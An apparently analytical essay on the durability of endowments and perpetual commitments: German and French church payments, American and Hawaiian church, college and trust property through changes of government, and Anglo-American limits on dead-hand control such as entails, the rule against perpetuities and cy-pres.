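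The dispute has become more urgent in eastern Germany. In June 2026, Thuringia's parliament rejected an AfD motion to end the payments, with the governing parties and the Left voting against it (taz, *Staatsgelder für Kirchen*, 2026). In neighboring Saxony-Anhalt, where only a fifth of residents are Christian, the conservative premier Sven Schulze warned in an interview that the AfD wanted to destroy the churches and that hundreds of their kindergartens, hospitals and nursing homes were at risk (Kathpress, *Ministerpräsident von Sachsen-Anhalt*). Some secularists resented having to choose sides. Gunnar Schedel argued in hpd's *Die Verteidigung kirchlicher Privilegien ist nicht antifaschistischer Auftrag* that opposing the far right did not require defending church privileges.

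In December 2026 Saxony-Anhalt's parliament elected Ulrich Siegmund as the AfD's first state premier, with some votes from outside the party. The churches are concerned, according to the Christian magazine PRO (2026). Siegmund's government probably cannot lawfully cancel the payments without a federal law on buy-outs. It could still withhold the money, as Prussia did in 1875, and leave the churches to sue. But Prussia's Catholics had the support of a large party, and Saxony-Anhalt's churches have far fewer voters behind them.

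### Why the two promises fared so differently

The contrast is not simply between an unreliable France and a reliable Germany, since France's second promise lasted for more than a century.

| Promise | How long it lasted | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1789 | Until 1794 | Fixed salaries in a collapsing currency |
| France, 1801 | Until 1905 | Government pay scales |
| Alsace-Moselle, 1801 | Still paid, after a break under the Nazis | A scale like that of civil servants |
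| German states, from 1803 | Still paid, with cuts and interruptions | Treaties and civil-service pay |

Strong constitutional wording did not protect the French clergy. The 1791 constitution made their pay part of the national debt, but the republic that followed was not bound by it. In 1797 the French government defaulted on two-thirds of the national debt, so the clergy might have lost most of their income even if their pay had remained part of that debt. The German constitution, by contrast, requires the payments to end, which has helped to preserve them because no state can complete a buy-out until the federal parliament sets the principles. Until then, the safest legal course is to continue paying.

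Who was owed the payments mattered more. By 1791 French priests were salaried officials, and the state could dismiss them, abolish their posts or drive them out of the country. German churches are legal bodies that can sue and sign treaties. German Catholics also had the Holy See to negotiate for them and, under the German Empire, a party that could bargain in parliament.

Governments also paid more reliably when they wanted something from the clergy. Bonaparte wanted peace and the power to supervise the clergy, and France in 1918 wanted the loyalty of Alsace. The Convention of 1794 wanted nothing from priests and badly needed money for war. These explanations overlap, because a government also has more reason to pay for the cooperation of a creditor backed by a political party or a treaty. Two countries are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

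Germany's payments have probably also lasted because they are small. They come to little more than a tenth of one percent of state spending, so canceling them would cause a political fight without fixing any budget. The church endowments seized in 1789 and 1803, by contrast, were large enough to rescue a treasury or compensate a prince.

This complicates the usual preference for owning assets over holding a promise. Church land was the more tempting target in both countries, and the promise that replaced it in Germany has lasted for more than two centuries. Under East German rule, however, ownership was safer. The land reform of 1945 broke up large private estates but exempted church land, and the churches kept their title even where collective farms worked the fields, while the state reduced its cash payments. In most of France, the salaries ended in 1905, but Catholics still worship free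 of charge in the older churches, which belong to the state or the local commune, and these owners pay for many of the repairs.

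## Endowments that survived a change of sovereign in the United States and Hawaii

France and the German princes treated church endowments as property the state could dispose of. American courts, by contrast, inherited a rule from English common law that when one sovereign replaces another, the new one takes over the old one's public property and powers, but private owners keep what they had. If a neighboring country annexed the Harbor Fund's city, the new rulers would get the city's government buildings, but the trustees would keep their shares. The rule would give much less protection to the extra $1,000 a year that the old government had promised.

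The rule is at least as old as an English case of 1608. Chief Justice John Marshall restated it in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), a dispute over land in Florida, which the United States had acquired from Spain. But it covers only property that was already private, and it does not stop the new government from passing its own laws. Both limits became clear after American independence.

### Virginia's parish farms

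Before independence, the Church of England was Virginia's official church. Each parish had a glebe, a farm of at least 200 acres that supported its minister. Parishes bought land with taxes that everyone paid, including Baptists and Presbyterians. They also received gifts, and some parishes owned enslaved people.

The new state confirmed in 1776, and several times in the 1780s, that the parishes could keep their property, and in 1789 the legislature resolved that the property should "be inviolably preserved". In 1802 the same legislature passed the Glebe Act, which required county officials to sell each glebe when it had no minister and spend the money on the poor. Ministers already living on a glebe could stay, so current beneficiaries did better than later ones, as they had in Tudor England.

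*From Disestablishment to Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (Penick, 2021) describes the long petition campaign behind the change. Baptists and Presbyterians argued that the public had paid for the glebes and should have them back. Episcopalians, as American Anglicans now called themselves, answered that the land was private property. The petitioners' argument was good for land bought with taxes but poor for land that donors had given.

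One parish sued, in *Turpin v. Lockett*. Edmund Pendleton, the head of Virginia's highest court and a loyal Episcopalian, died the day before he was due to give his opinion, supposedly with a draft striking down the act beside him. His replacement, St. George Tucker, had quietly let the legislators who elected him know that he approved of the act. The court divided on the question in 1804, which left a lower judge's dismissal of the suit in place (Wythepedia, *Turpin v. Locket*).

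Tucker reasoned that the old parish corporations had depended on the king and ended with royal government, and that the legislature could dissolve the new ones because it had created them in 1784. He cited Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries as one precedent. Over the following decades Virginia's counties seized more than 35,000 acres and dozens of enslaved people. They also auctioned churches, pews and communion silver, which the act had not authorized.

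In *Terrett v. Taylor* (1815), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a church kept its land after the American Revolution. Christ Church in Alexandria had bought a 516-acre glebe, land meant to support its minister, in 1770. The land became part of the District of Columbia in 1801, but officials from Fairfax County, Virginia, still claimed it. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the end of royal government did not destroy the church's property rights any more than it destroyed anyone else's. He added that even if the land had passed to the state, Virginia's 1776 law had granted it back, and a legislature could not revoke its own grant. Story thus held that one legislature could bind the next, at least when it gave property away, which the French deputy Anson had denied.

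Near the end of his opinion, Story mentioned a much simpler reason for the church to win, which was that Virginia had no power over land in the federal district. This let Virginia treat the ruling as irrelevant to land inside its borders. The Alexandria church was able to sell its farm, and a later U.S. Supreme Court case, *Mason v. Muncaster*, describes its wardens accepting promissory notes from the buyers. Parishes in Virginia kept losing theirs. In 1830 Tucker's son Henry, by then a judge himself, upheld another seizure and declared that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction over the subject.

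### A missionary society's land in Vermont

Vermont was the only other state to confiscate Anglican land. Before the Revolution the royal governor of New Hampshire, which claimed the area, had divided new towns into shares. In 1761 he gave one of the 68 shares in the town of New Haven to the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel in Foreign Parts, an English corporation that paid for clergy in the colonies. Other towns set aside a share as a glebe.

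In 1794 Vermont gave the society's land to the towns to support schools. New Haven leased part of its share forever to a settler named William Wheeler for $5.50 a year. The society had never used or claimed the land, but it eventually sued to get it back. The town's lawyer, Daniel Webster, argued that a foreign corporation could not hold land in Vermont, where no court could supervise it.

The Supreme Court ruled for the society in *Society for the Propagation of the Gospel in Foreign Parts v. New-Haven* (1823). It held that a corporation had the same property rights as a person and that independence had left those rights intact. The peace treaty of 1783 had also barred further confiscations, a treaty of 1794 had confirmed British subjects' titles, and the War of 1812 had not canceled those titles.

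This protection applied only if the intended recipient already owned the land. In *Town of Pawlet v. Clark* (1815), the Court let another Vermont town keep its glebe because no Anglican church had existed there before the Revolution to receive the land. Title had therefore stayed with the Crown and passed to the state. Land set aside for any institution that does not yet exist runs the same risk.

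Money that American institutions had left in London fared worse. An English charity had been paying the College of William and Mary in Virginia to educate Native American children. After independence, an English court redirected the income because it could no longer supervise the college. Another court refused to give the state of Maryland bank stock that trustees had held for the colonial government, reasoning that the colonial government no longer existed and that the stock now belonged to the Crown. Maryland recovered the money only after years of negotiation.

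In Vermont, the 1823 ruling changed who received the rent. The society later transferred its lots to the state's Episcopal diocese, which was still collecting rent on one of them at the time of *Mikell v. Town of Williston* (1971). The Episcopal Diocese of Vermont's *Procedures for Obtaining Quitclaim Deeds for SPG and Glebe Lands* (2025) explains how landholders can clear these obligations from their titles.

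But the society had lost most of the land's value through its own leases, because the rents had become almost worthless. *Propagating Imperialism*, published by the land conservation group UVLT (2021), describes a lease that Josiah Ware of Thetford signed in 1824, a year after the society defeated a state legislature in court. Ware agreed to pay 99 cents a year for what amounted to a permanent lease. American consumer prices have risen roughly thirtyfold since then, so the rent would have to be nearly $30 to buy what it did in 1824.

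### Dartmouth College

Dartmouth College in New Hampshire received its charter from George III in 1769. In 1816 a newly elected legislature renamed it Dartmouth University, enlarged its board and gave the governor power to appoint the new members. The old trustees sued William Woodward, an officer of the college who had taken its records and seal to the university. New Hampshire's highest court ruled against the trustees because it considered the college a public institution.

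The trustees appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. Webster, now defending an endowment, told the justices that *Terrett* had practically settled the case. In 1819 the Court agreed that the state had acted unlawfully. Marshall held that the charter was a contract, that the Revolution had not ended it, and that the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. He had argued that charters were irrevocable as a Virginia legislator in the 1780s, and Penick suggests that the quarrel over Virginia's church shaped his opinion.

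The university closed immediately after this ruling, and the old trustees recovered the buildings it had occupied. But Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the right to amend a charter when granting it. States soon did this routinely, so the protection was weaker for corporations founded later.

The trustees were also defending an institution that had neglected some of its intended beneficiaries. Samson Occom, a Mohegan minister, had raised money in Britain to educate Native Americans, and much of that money went into founding Dartmouth. The charter named "youth of the Indian tribes" ahead of English students, yet fewer than 20 Native Americans graduated in the college's first 200 years. Dartmouth easily passes the tests for legal body and assets, but it largely failed these beneficiaries until the 1970s.

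### Trinity Church in New York

Trinity Church received a royal charter in 1697 and a large farm in Manhattan from Queen Anne in 1705, which brought its land to about 215 acres. The charter set a rent of one peppercorn a year, and in 1976 the church presented Queen Elizabeth II with 279 peppercorns in back rent.

Trinity's farm came from the king, and New York's constitution of 1777 preserved royal land grants and charters made before October 1775. Without that protection, Trinity would probably have been in more danger than Virginia's parishes. Story conceded in *Terrett* that a state might have a slightly more plausible claim to land that came from the king, and Trinity's leaders had sided with the British during the war. In 1784 the legislature ended the church's official privileges and replaced its loyalist vestry, or governing board, with supporters of independence, including James Duane,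 the city's mayor, and Robert R. Livingston, the state's leading judge in equity cases.

The church therefore kept its land under new leaders. Its opponents in court all lost. They included generations of people who claimed descent from Anneke Jans, a Dutch settler whose family had owned part of the farm.

Trinity gave away or sold most of the 215 acres, including land for what became Columbia University. It still owns about 14 acres in what is now one of the world's most expensive property markets, and unlike the missionary society, it could eventually charge modern rents. In 2015 Norway's oil fund paid $1.56 billion for a 44 percent share in 11 of Trinity's office buildings, and in 2019 the New York Times put the church's whole portfolio at $6 billion.

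| Property | What the court or legislature decided | Who held it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia glebes | Divided court let the Glebe Act stand (1804) | Counties, then private buyers |
| Alexandria glebe | Independence did not forfeit church land (1815) | The church, which could then sell it |
| Pawlet glebe, Vermont | No church had existed to own it (1815) | The town |
| Missionary society's Vermont land | The state's seizure was void (1823) | The society, then the diocese |
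| Dartmouth College | The charter was a binding contract (1819) | The original board |
| Trinity Church | Legislature kept the charter but changed the vestry (1784) | The church |

Political support is a better explanation for these results than the quality of the owner's title, which fits them poorly. A large bloc of Virginia voters resented the old church, and its parishes lost their land even though they had bought or been given most of it. Some of New York's new leaders belonged to Trinity, which kept its farm despite having received it from the English Crown. Court rulings mattered most when they were hard to evade, as in Dartmouth's case, where the Supreme Court reviewed a state's own judgment about property inside that state.

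### A princess's schools in Hawaii

Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a great-granddaughter of the king who had united Hawaii, died in 1884. She left about 375,000 acres, roughly 9 percent of the islands, to five trustees to build and maintain two schools, one for boys and one for girls. She instructed the trustees in her will to keep the land unless a sale was necessary for the schools or in the best interest of the estate. The judges of the kingdom's Supreme Court would fill vacancies on the board. The boys' school opened in 1887.

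In January 1893 a group of mostly white businessmen and lawyers, with American marines ashore in Honolulu, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani. They formed a provisional government and then a republic. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and made it a state in 1959. Throughout, the trust now known as Kamehameha Schools kept its legal identity and its land. Its endowment is worth about $15 billion and includes about 360,000 acres.

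Hawaii's other great landed estate, the Crown lands, did not survive the change of regime as an endowment. In 1848 King Kamehameha III divided much of the country between the government and himself. His share became the Crown lands, which supported the monarch. An 1865 law prohibited their sale, a restriction they shared with waqfs. The republic's constitution of 1894 declared them government property, free of any trust. At annexation the republic handed over about 1.8 million acres of Crown and government land to the United States, without paying the queen or obtaining the consent of the Hawaiian people.

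Liliʻuokalani sued the United States for the Crown lands. In 1910 the Court of Claims ruled that the lands had belonged to the office of monarch, not to her, and had passed to the new government when the office ceased to exist. Tucker had made much the same argument about Virginia's parish corporations.

The lands kept some public purpose. Congress required their income to benefit Hawaii's inhabitants, and at statehood it transferred about 1.4 million acres to the new state for five purposes, one of them "the betterment of the conditions of native Hawaiians". But the state may choose which of the five to serve, and the share for Native Hawaiians has been disputed for decades. Since 2022 the state has paid $21.5 million a year to the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, an agency that works for Native Hawaiians.

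By comparison, if Kamehameha Schools spent 4 percent of its endowment each year, it would spend

$15 billion × 0.04 = $600 million

This is about 28 times the agency's payment, from about a quarter of the state's acreage. The comparison is rough because much of the public land is forest or mountain and supports other public uses. Even so, Native Hawaiians have had a far more valuable claim on the private trust than on the lands their own government once held.

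### Did the trust form make the difference?

The estate's survival may not show that private trusts can withstand a change of sovereign, because its trustees belonged to the circle that took power. The five trustees named in Bishop's will included William O. Smith, who helped plan the overthrow and became the new government's attorney general, and Samuel Damon, who became its finance minister. Sanford Dole, its president, had just left the court that appointed trustees. These officials had little reason to attack a trust that their friends controlled, and they might have paid more attention to an estate run by the queen's allies.

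The government that replaced Liliʻuokalani was hostile to her and imprisoned her in 1895 after a failed royalist uprising. She lost the Crown lands but kept private land of her own, and in 1909 she put it into a trust for orphaned Hawaiian children that still operates. The two holdings had the same owner and faced the same government, and differed only in legal status, so private ownership evidently offered some protection even without friends in power.

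But the new government also had much more to gain from taking the Crown lands. It wanted land to sell to settlers, and the 1865 law had given it a plausible argument that these lands were public. It had another reason to respect private titles, since its supporters owned sugar plantations and hoped to join a country whose constitution protected property. The queen's case therefore weakens the objection but does not fully answer it.

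Her case also shows the value of private ownership more than of trusts, since her trust came after annexation. A trust did help keep an estate together, and Bishop's trustees had instructions to keep the land. Many ordinary Hawaiians received small plots in the land division of 1848 to 1855, but many of their families later lost them through debt, sale or defective paperwork.

Those instructions mattered, because another royal trust went through the same upheavals and ended up with much less. King Lunalilo, who died in 1874, left a large estate to support elderly Hawaiians. His trustees sold the land to build and run a home for them. The home still exists, but the estate missed more than a century of rising land values and is now tiny compared with Bishop's. Kamehameha Schools is unusually successful even among Hawaiian trusts, and its fame may reflect survivorship bias.

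### Forced sales and captured trustees

The most serious legal challenge to the trust's land came under American rule. In the 1960s Hawaii's legislature found that 72 private landowners held 47 percent of the state's land. Many families owned their houses but had to lease the ground beneath them from estates like Bishop's. A 1967 law allowed tenants to ask a state agency to buy the land, even if the owner refused to sell, and resell it to them.

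The trustees objected that the state was taking land from one private party and giving it to another. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, ruling that breaking up concentrated ownership was a legitimate public purpose. The law overrode the founder's wish to keep the land, but the state had to arrange fair compensation.

Kamehameha Schools received large sums for its residential land and invested $500 million in the investment bank Goldman Sachs, a stake that rose greatly in value after the bank went public in 1999. The trust lost particular pieces of land but kept their value because it was paid in money it could invest elsewhere, whereas Egypt's charitable waqfs got government bonds for their farmland.

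The trust's new wealth made a seat on its board more attractive, and by the 1990s each trustee received between $800,000 and $1 million a year. The judges who chose trustees had appointed well-connected politicians, including Henry Peters, who was speaker of Hawaii's House of Representatives when he became a trustee in 1984, and Richard Wong, a former president of the state Senate.

In 1997 students, parents and alumni marched to protest how the trustees were running the schools. That August five respected local figures, including a federal judge, published a newspaper essay called "Broken Trust". It accused the trustees of enriching themselves and the judges of making political appointments. Margery Bronster, the state attorney general, investigated and sought to remove the trustees, accusing them of self-dealing and of withholding income from the schools. In April 1999 the state Senate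 refused to confirm Bronster for a second term.

The federal tax authorities were harder to stop. They threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption unless the trustees left. Losing the exemption could have cost the trust hundreds of millions of dollars. In May 1999 a judge removed four of the trustees and accepted the resignation of the fifth. The state's Supreme Court had already stopped choosing trustees. A probate court now appoints them, and they are paid much less.

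Political connections probably helped protect the trust in 1893. A century later, similar connections let trustees exploit it and made them hard to remove. The beneficiaries exposed the problem, but an authority from outside Hawaii had to force a solution. If a resource commitment depends on a single government for both protection and supervision, there may be no other authority to correct its managers once they have captured that government.

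### Who may attend the schools

The current dispute is over who should benefit from the trust. Bishop's will asked the trustees to favor Hawaiians when helping orphans and the poor, but it did not limit the schools to Hawaiians. The trustees adopted a general admissions preference for Native Hawaiians, which her husband, Charles Bishop, said matched her intentions. In practice, nearly all students have Hawaiian ancestry.

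A rejected applicant challenged the preference under Section 1981, an 1866 federal law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. The federal appeals court upheld the policy 8 to 7 in 2006. Education Week's *Law & Courts* (2006) quotes the majority's description of the schools as a private institution that "receives no federal funds". The applicant asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, but the schools settled for $7 million before the Court decided whether to take it.

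In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Students for Fair Admissions, the group that brought those cases, sued Kamehameha Schools in October 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Students for Fair Admissions v. Trustees of the Estate*, the group argues that the schools admit nobody without Hawaiian ancestry unless every Hawaiian applicant already has a place, and that this never happens. It also argues that if Section 1981 contains an exception for Native Hawaiians, the exception is unconstitutional. The court papers record an attempt to intervene on behalf of the Hawaiian Kingdom, the government overthrown in 1893.

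So far the case has been about whether the plaintiffs can sue. Two are teenagers whom the schools rejected, and two are families who never applied. *Teens Suing Kamehameha Didn't Have Scores To Get In, Lawyer Says* (Lovell, 2026) reports on a May 2026 hearing. The schools' lawyer said that staff first score and rank applicants without considering ancestry, and that the two teenagers had ranked too low for ancestry to matter. The plaintiffs' lawyer wanted to check the whole process for bias and compared the policy to a "White's Only" sign that would make applying pointless. The group plans to take the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

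A victory for the plaintiffs would leave the endowment and its land untouched, but Hawaiian children would have to compete for places on equal terms with all other applicants. The schools might have little basis for resisting, since their preference for Hawaiian applicants applies only "to the extent permitted by law" (Fortune, 2025).

The judge, Micah Smith, heard further arguments on November 17, 2026. In early December he indicated that the evidence so far did not show that the teenagers had been "denied an equal opportunity to compete", according to *Judge Questions Discrimination Claims In Kamehameha Admissions Lawsuit* (Lovell, 2026). But on December 7, *Federal judge defers Kamehameha Schools' request to dismiss admissions lawsuit* (Ordonio, 2026) reported that he had put off deciding whether to dismiss the case.

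## Private perpetual trusts and the law against dead-hand control

American courts protected Dartmouth College and Alexandria's church farm from new governments. But judges and legislators in England and America have spent more than seven centuries limiting how long an owner's instructions can control property after death, which lawyers call dead-hand control. A commitment can therefore end without a seizure or a change of rulers, because a court or legislature decides that it has lasted long enough.

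### Mortmain and entails

The phrase "dead hand" comes from "mortmain", an old legal French word with the same meaning. In medieval England, a lord collected a payment when a tenant's land passed to an heir, and controlled the land while the heir was a child. A monastery never died or left an heir, so a lord lost this income for good when a tenant gave land to a monastery. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 banned such gifts and let the lord take the land if a tenant made one anyway. Many donors bought royal licenses that exempted their gifts from the ban.

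Parliament passed another mortmain act in 1736, this time because it feared that dying people would give their land to charity and leave their families with nothing. The act voided gifts of land to charity by will, though it exempted the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, along with Eton, Winchester and Westminster. Parliament repealed the last of these restrictions in 1960. The mortmain laws targeted churches and charities, and they did more to prevent new endowments than to end old ones.

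A statute of 1285 let English landowners keep land in a family by granting it to a person and "the heirs of his body". Judges came to treat such a grant, called an entail, as binding on every later generation. Each holder could use the land for life but could not sell it outright, because it had to pass to the next heir. Cronan notes in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that much of England's land was entailed by the fifteenth century. Holders could not sell a field to pay for repairs, and a lender who accepted entailed land as security could lose that security when the borrower died.

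Judges let holders escape an entail through a sham lawsuit called the common recovery. A friend of the holder claimed to be the land's true owner. The holder replied that a third man had guaranteed the title and called on him to defend it. The third man failed to do so, and the court gave the land to the friend. It also ordered the third man to compensate the holder's heirs with land of equal value, but the parties had chosen a man who owned none. The friend then returned the land to the holder, free of the entail.

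Landowners responded with the strict settlement. A father held the land only for life, and his eldest son was next in line under an entail. When the son came of age or married, he usually agreed to take only a life interest too, often in return for an immediate income, and the entail was resettled on his own unborn son. As a result, no adult in possession ever held an interest that a common recovery could break. Some estates stayed in one family for centuries this way, but only because each generation agreed to renew the arrangement.

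Most American states abolished entails after independence, partly to prevent a hereditary aristocracy. In 1833 England replaced the sham lawsuit used to break entails with a simple deed, and it has allowed no new entails since 1997. Abolishing entails did not harm charities, because entails served families.

### The rule against perpetuities

Owners also tried to control property through wills and trusts that left it to people not yet born. English judges responded by developing the rule against perpetuities between the 1680s and 1833. Under this rule, a future gift is valid only if it is certain to "vest", or else fail, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being"). A gift vests when its recipient is known and has no condition left to meet.

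Suppose Clara dies and leaves $1 million in trust. Her son Daniel will receive the income for life, and the capital will then go to those of his children who reach 21. Daniel is the life in being. His children will all be born before he dies or within a few months afterward, and the rule allows for pregnancy. The gift is valid because each child will either reach 21 or die before that age within 21 years of Daniel's death.

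Now suppose Clara's will says 25 instead of 21. Daniel could have another child after her death and die when that child is two. The child would turn 25 about 23 years after Daniel's death, which would be two years too late if everyone else alive when Clara died had also died by the time Daniel did. Under the traditional rule, this possibility alone voids the gift to all of Daniel's children, even if one of them is already 24.

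The rule against perpetuities could be absurdly strict. In *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, Dukeminier and Krier describe the "fertile octogenarian", a beneficiary whom the law presumes able to have more children at any age. Many American states later decided to wait and see whether a gift vested in time, and about half adopted a fixed waiting period of 90 years as an alternative to the old test.

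The original period had a sensible basis, however. A father might have good reason to keep land from a son he knew to be incompetent, but he knew nothing about people not yet born. Judges therefore let his wishes govern for the lifetimes of people he could have known, plus the childhood of the next generation. In practice, this limited most private trusts to about a century.

Charitable trusts can last forever because the public benefits from them, so the rule against perpetuities never required Kamehameha Schools to end. But generosity alone does not make a trust charitable. In 1951 Virginia's highest court considered a will that left money to give equal cash sums to young pupils at a school in Winchester every Easter and Christmas. The court ruled that the trust was private, not charitable, because the children could spend the money on anything and did not have to be poor. The rule against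 perpetuities therefore made the trust void.

The Harbor Fund could fail for the same reason, since it sends equal checks to rich and poor residents forever. Any universal dividend may have this problem, because a trust that pays people regardless of need may not count as a charity. The fund's founder might have to limit the payments to residents in need, create the trust somewhere without the rule, or ask the legislature for a special law.

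Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, used nearly all the time the rule allowed. He left most of his children small annual incomes and withheld his main fortune until 21 years after his last surviving grandchild died. That grandchild died in 1989, the trust ended in 2010, and 12 descendants shared about $100 million the following year.

A common claim is that the estate had lost about 75 percent of its real value. Published estimates of Burt's fortune at his death range from $40 million to $90 million. American consumer prices rose about thirteenfold between 1919 and 2011, so the lower estimate gives:

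$40 million × 13 = $520 million

On that basis the loss was about 81 percent, and on the higher estimate it was more than 90 percent. A loss of 75 percent implies a starting value of about $31 million. The claim is therefore plausible, and may even understate how much the fortune shrank. But it does not show that the trustees invested badly. The estimates are of Burt's wealth, not of what the trustees received after taxes and debts, and the family also took out money through annual payments and legal settlements. A proper calculation of the investment return would have to account for the taxes, debts and withdrawals. A fund that declines by only 1.5 percent a year loses three-quarters of its value over 92 years.

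Burt's trust lasted as long as he wanted and paid the people he had chosen, but most of his children and grandchildren died without receiving the fortune.

### Limits on accumulating income

Like Burt, the London merchant Peter Thellusson favored his distant descendants over his children. When he died in 1797, he left about £600,000, as well as land. He told his trustees to reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. They would then divide the fund among the senior male heirs of his three sons. His family sued, but the courts upheld the will because it complied with the rule against perpetuities.

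The trust lasted 63 years. If £600,000 had grown at 5 percent for that long, it would have reached:

£600,000 × 1.05^63 ≈ £13 million

Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800 to prevent large private fortunes from building up while living relatives went without. The Act limited how long trustees could save income instead of paying it out. Founders could choose among several periods, such as their own lifetime or the 21 years after their death.

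The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but that trust ended with only slightly more than it started with, as Adam Hirsch notes in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. "Immortal Longings", the essay by the legal historian Lawrence Friedman that Hirsch was reviewing, argues that instructions to accumulate invite lawsuits and that even unsuccessful suits reduce the capital.

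England's limit on accumulating income also covered charities. A reform that took effect in 2010 removed the limit for new private trusts but kept a 21-year limit for charities, so that money given for the public's benefit would reach the public. American courts have generally asked whether a charity's plan to accumulate income is reasonable. Two cases from Pennsylvania and Massachusetts suggest how much accumulation they will allow.

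Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, after which the fund would be worth £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

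When the funds came due around 1990, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Franklin had assumed that there would always be enough reliable borrowers and that every loan would earn its full 5 percent. But apprenticeship declined in the nineteenth century, so fewer people qualified, and some borrowers did not repay. The managers eventually put much of the money into other investments and kinds of loans.

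Even so, the results were remarkable for gifts worth about $4,400 each when Franklin died. Both funds lasted 200 years, and Boston had already spent most of its fund's first-century growth on a technical school. The funds fell short of Franklin's forecast but came closer to serving his purpose, since much of the money went to training and education for working people.

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was more ambitious. In the mid-twentieth century he put about $2.8 million into a series of trusts designed to last for 500 or 1,000 years. Most of the income would accumulate, and the final sum would go to Pennsylvania, which he hoped would then be able to abolish taxes. A modest return is enough to show the problem with this plan. At 3 percent a year, his money would grow in 1,000 years to:

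$2.8 million × 1.03^1000 ≈ $19 quintillion

This is well over 100,000 times the present annual output of the world economy. No investment can grow faster than the economy indefinitely, because its owner would eventually own everything. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the accumulation was unreasonable and void, even though the state was supposed to inherit the money. The income went instead to the Unitarian Universalists, the religious body Holdeen had chosen to receive a small share while the rest accumulated. Since 1984, some of it has supported poor and marginalized people in India, in keeping with an interest Holdeen had written into several of the trusts.

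These outcomes are fairly encouraging evidence that long trusts can survive. Burt's, Thellusson's and Franklin's trusts all lasted for the period their founders had set, and only the one with a far longer term was cut short. But these trusts are a poor sample of trusts in general, because lawyers remember them for being strange.

### Changing a charity's purpose

A charity that can last forever will probably outlive its original purpose. The doctrine of cy-près, from the French for "as near as", lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impractical. Traditionally, the court also had to find that the founder had a general wish to help and would rather have changed the purpose than returned the money to the heirs.

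Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. By the time the Massachusetts courts settled the dispute over his will, the country had abolished slavery. In 1867 the state's highest court redirected the money to educating formerly enslaved people. Jackson had never instructed that the money be used this way, but his fund passed the test for purpose reasonably well.

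Hirsch notes that judges tend to find a general charitable wish even when the founder probably had none. A model law that many states have adopted presumes such a wish, and after 21 years nobody can challenge the presumption. Hirsch concludes that charities eventually keep their founders' names but not their visions.

A conservation easement permanently restricts development of a landowner's property, usually to protect nature. In *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements*, McLaughlin (2005) argues that courts should enforce the restriction only while it still benefits the public enough to justify it. The courts' cy-près power in general could rest on the same kind of bargain, in which society exempts charitable founders from the rule against perpetuities and courts may in return revise their instructions.

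Changing a dead donor's conditions in court can be expensive. In 1949 the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 artworks to Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, on condition that it never sell them. Fisk later ran short of money and spent more than six years in court before it could sell a half share in the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million. *Time to Sever the Dead Hand* (Leslie 2013) uses the case to illustrate the cost of a doctrine that requires courts to keep looking for a dead donor's wishes.

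Beneficiaries and courts can also end or change a private trust. In England, the beneficiaries can end a trust early if they are all adults and all agree, a rule dating from *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841). American courts usually refuse to allow this if it would defeat an important purpose of the founder, but they will sometimes override a particular instruction. In 1931, for example, a New York court let Joseph Pulitzer's trustees sell their shares in his failing newspaper, the *World*, although he had forbidden the sale in his will.

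If the Harbor Fund were an English private trust, its 200,000 residents could not take $50,000 each now instead of $2,000 a year, even if they preferred to, because future residents are also beneficiaries and cannot consent. Egypt's 1952 law removed this protection when it divided family waqfs among the people then entitled to the income.

### The minimum payout for American foundations

Cy-près determines what a charity's money is for, but it does not require the charity to spend any of it. American law had no such requirement until 1969, when Congress responded to complaints of abuse by making private foundations distribute at least 6 percent of their assets each year. Congress lowered the rate to 5 percent in 1976. Universities, churches and most other public charities are exempt. Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed closing every foundation after 25 years, but Mintz and Hagle's *Perpetuity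 or Bust* reports that the Senate rejected the idea and that Congress has not seriously considered it since.

A 5 percent payout does not force a foundation to close, but it can wear the endowment down. Suppose a foundation earns 4 percent a year after inflation and costs, and then spends 5 percent of what it has. Its real value is multiplied each year by:

1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988

After 50 years it will have lost about 45 percent of its purchasing power. With returns of 6 percent it would grow slightly instead.

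Mintz and Hagle, who work for the MacArthur Foundation, describe a study of hypothetical foundations over the years 1950 to 1998. By 1968, a foundation that spent 5 percent a year was giving more annually than one that spent 6 percent. This would happen after 17 or 18 years whatever the market did, because the foundation that spends 6 percent starts by giving a fifth more, but its giving shrinks by about 1 percent a year relative to the other's. A board cannot use the study to determine whether a dollar does more good now or in 20 years.

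Some donors have decided that their money does more good if spent now. The Gates Foundation plans to spend its whole endowment and close by 2045. Its founder chose that date, so the closure should not count as a failure.

### Why American states abandoned the rule

While Congress made foundations spend more, a change to the tax code gave states a reason to let private trusts last forever. The federal government taxes large estates when their owners die. Until 1986, a family could avoid this tax for several generations by putting its wealth in a trust that paid each generation only an income for life. Since the children never owned the capital, it was not taxed when they died.

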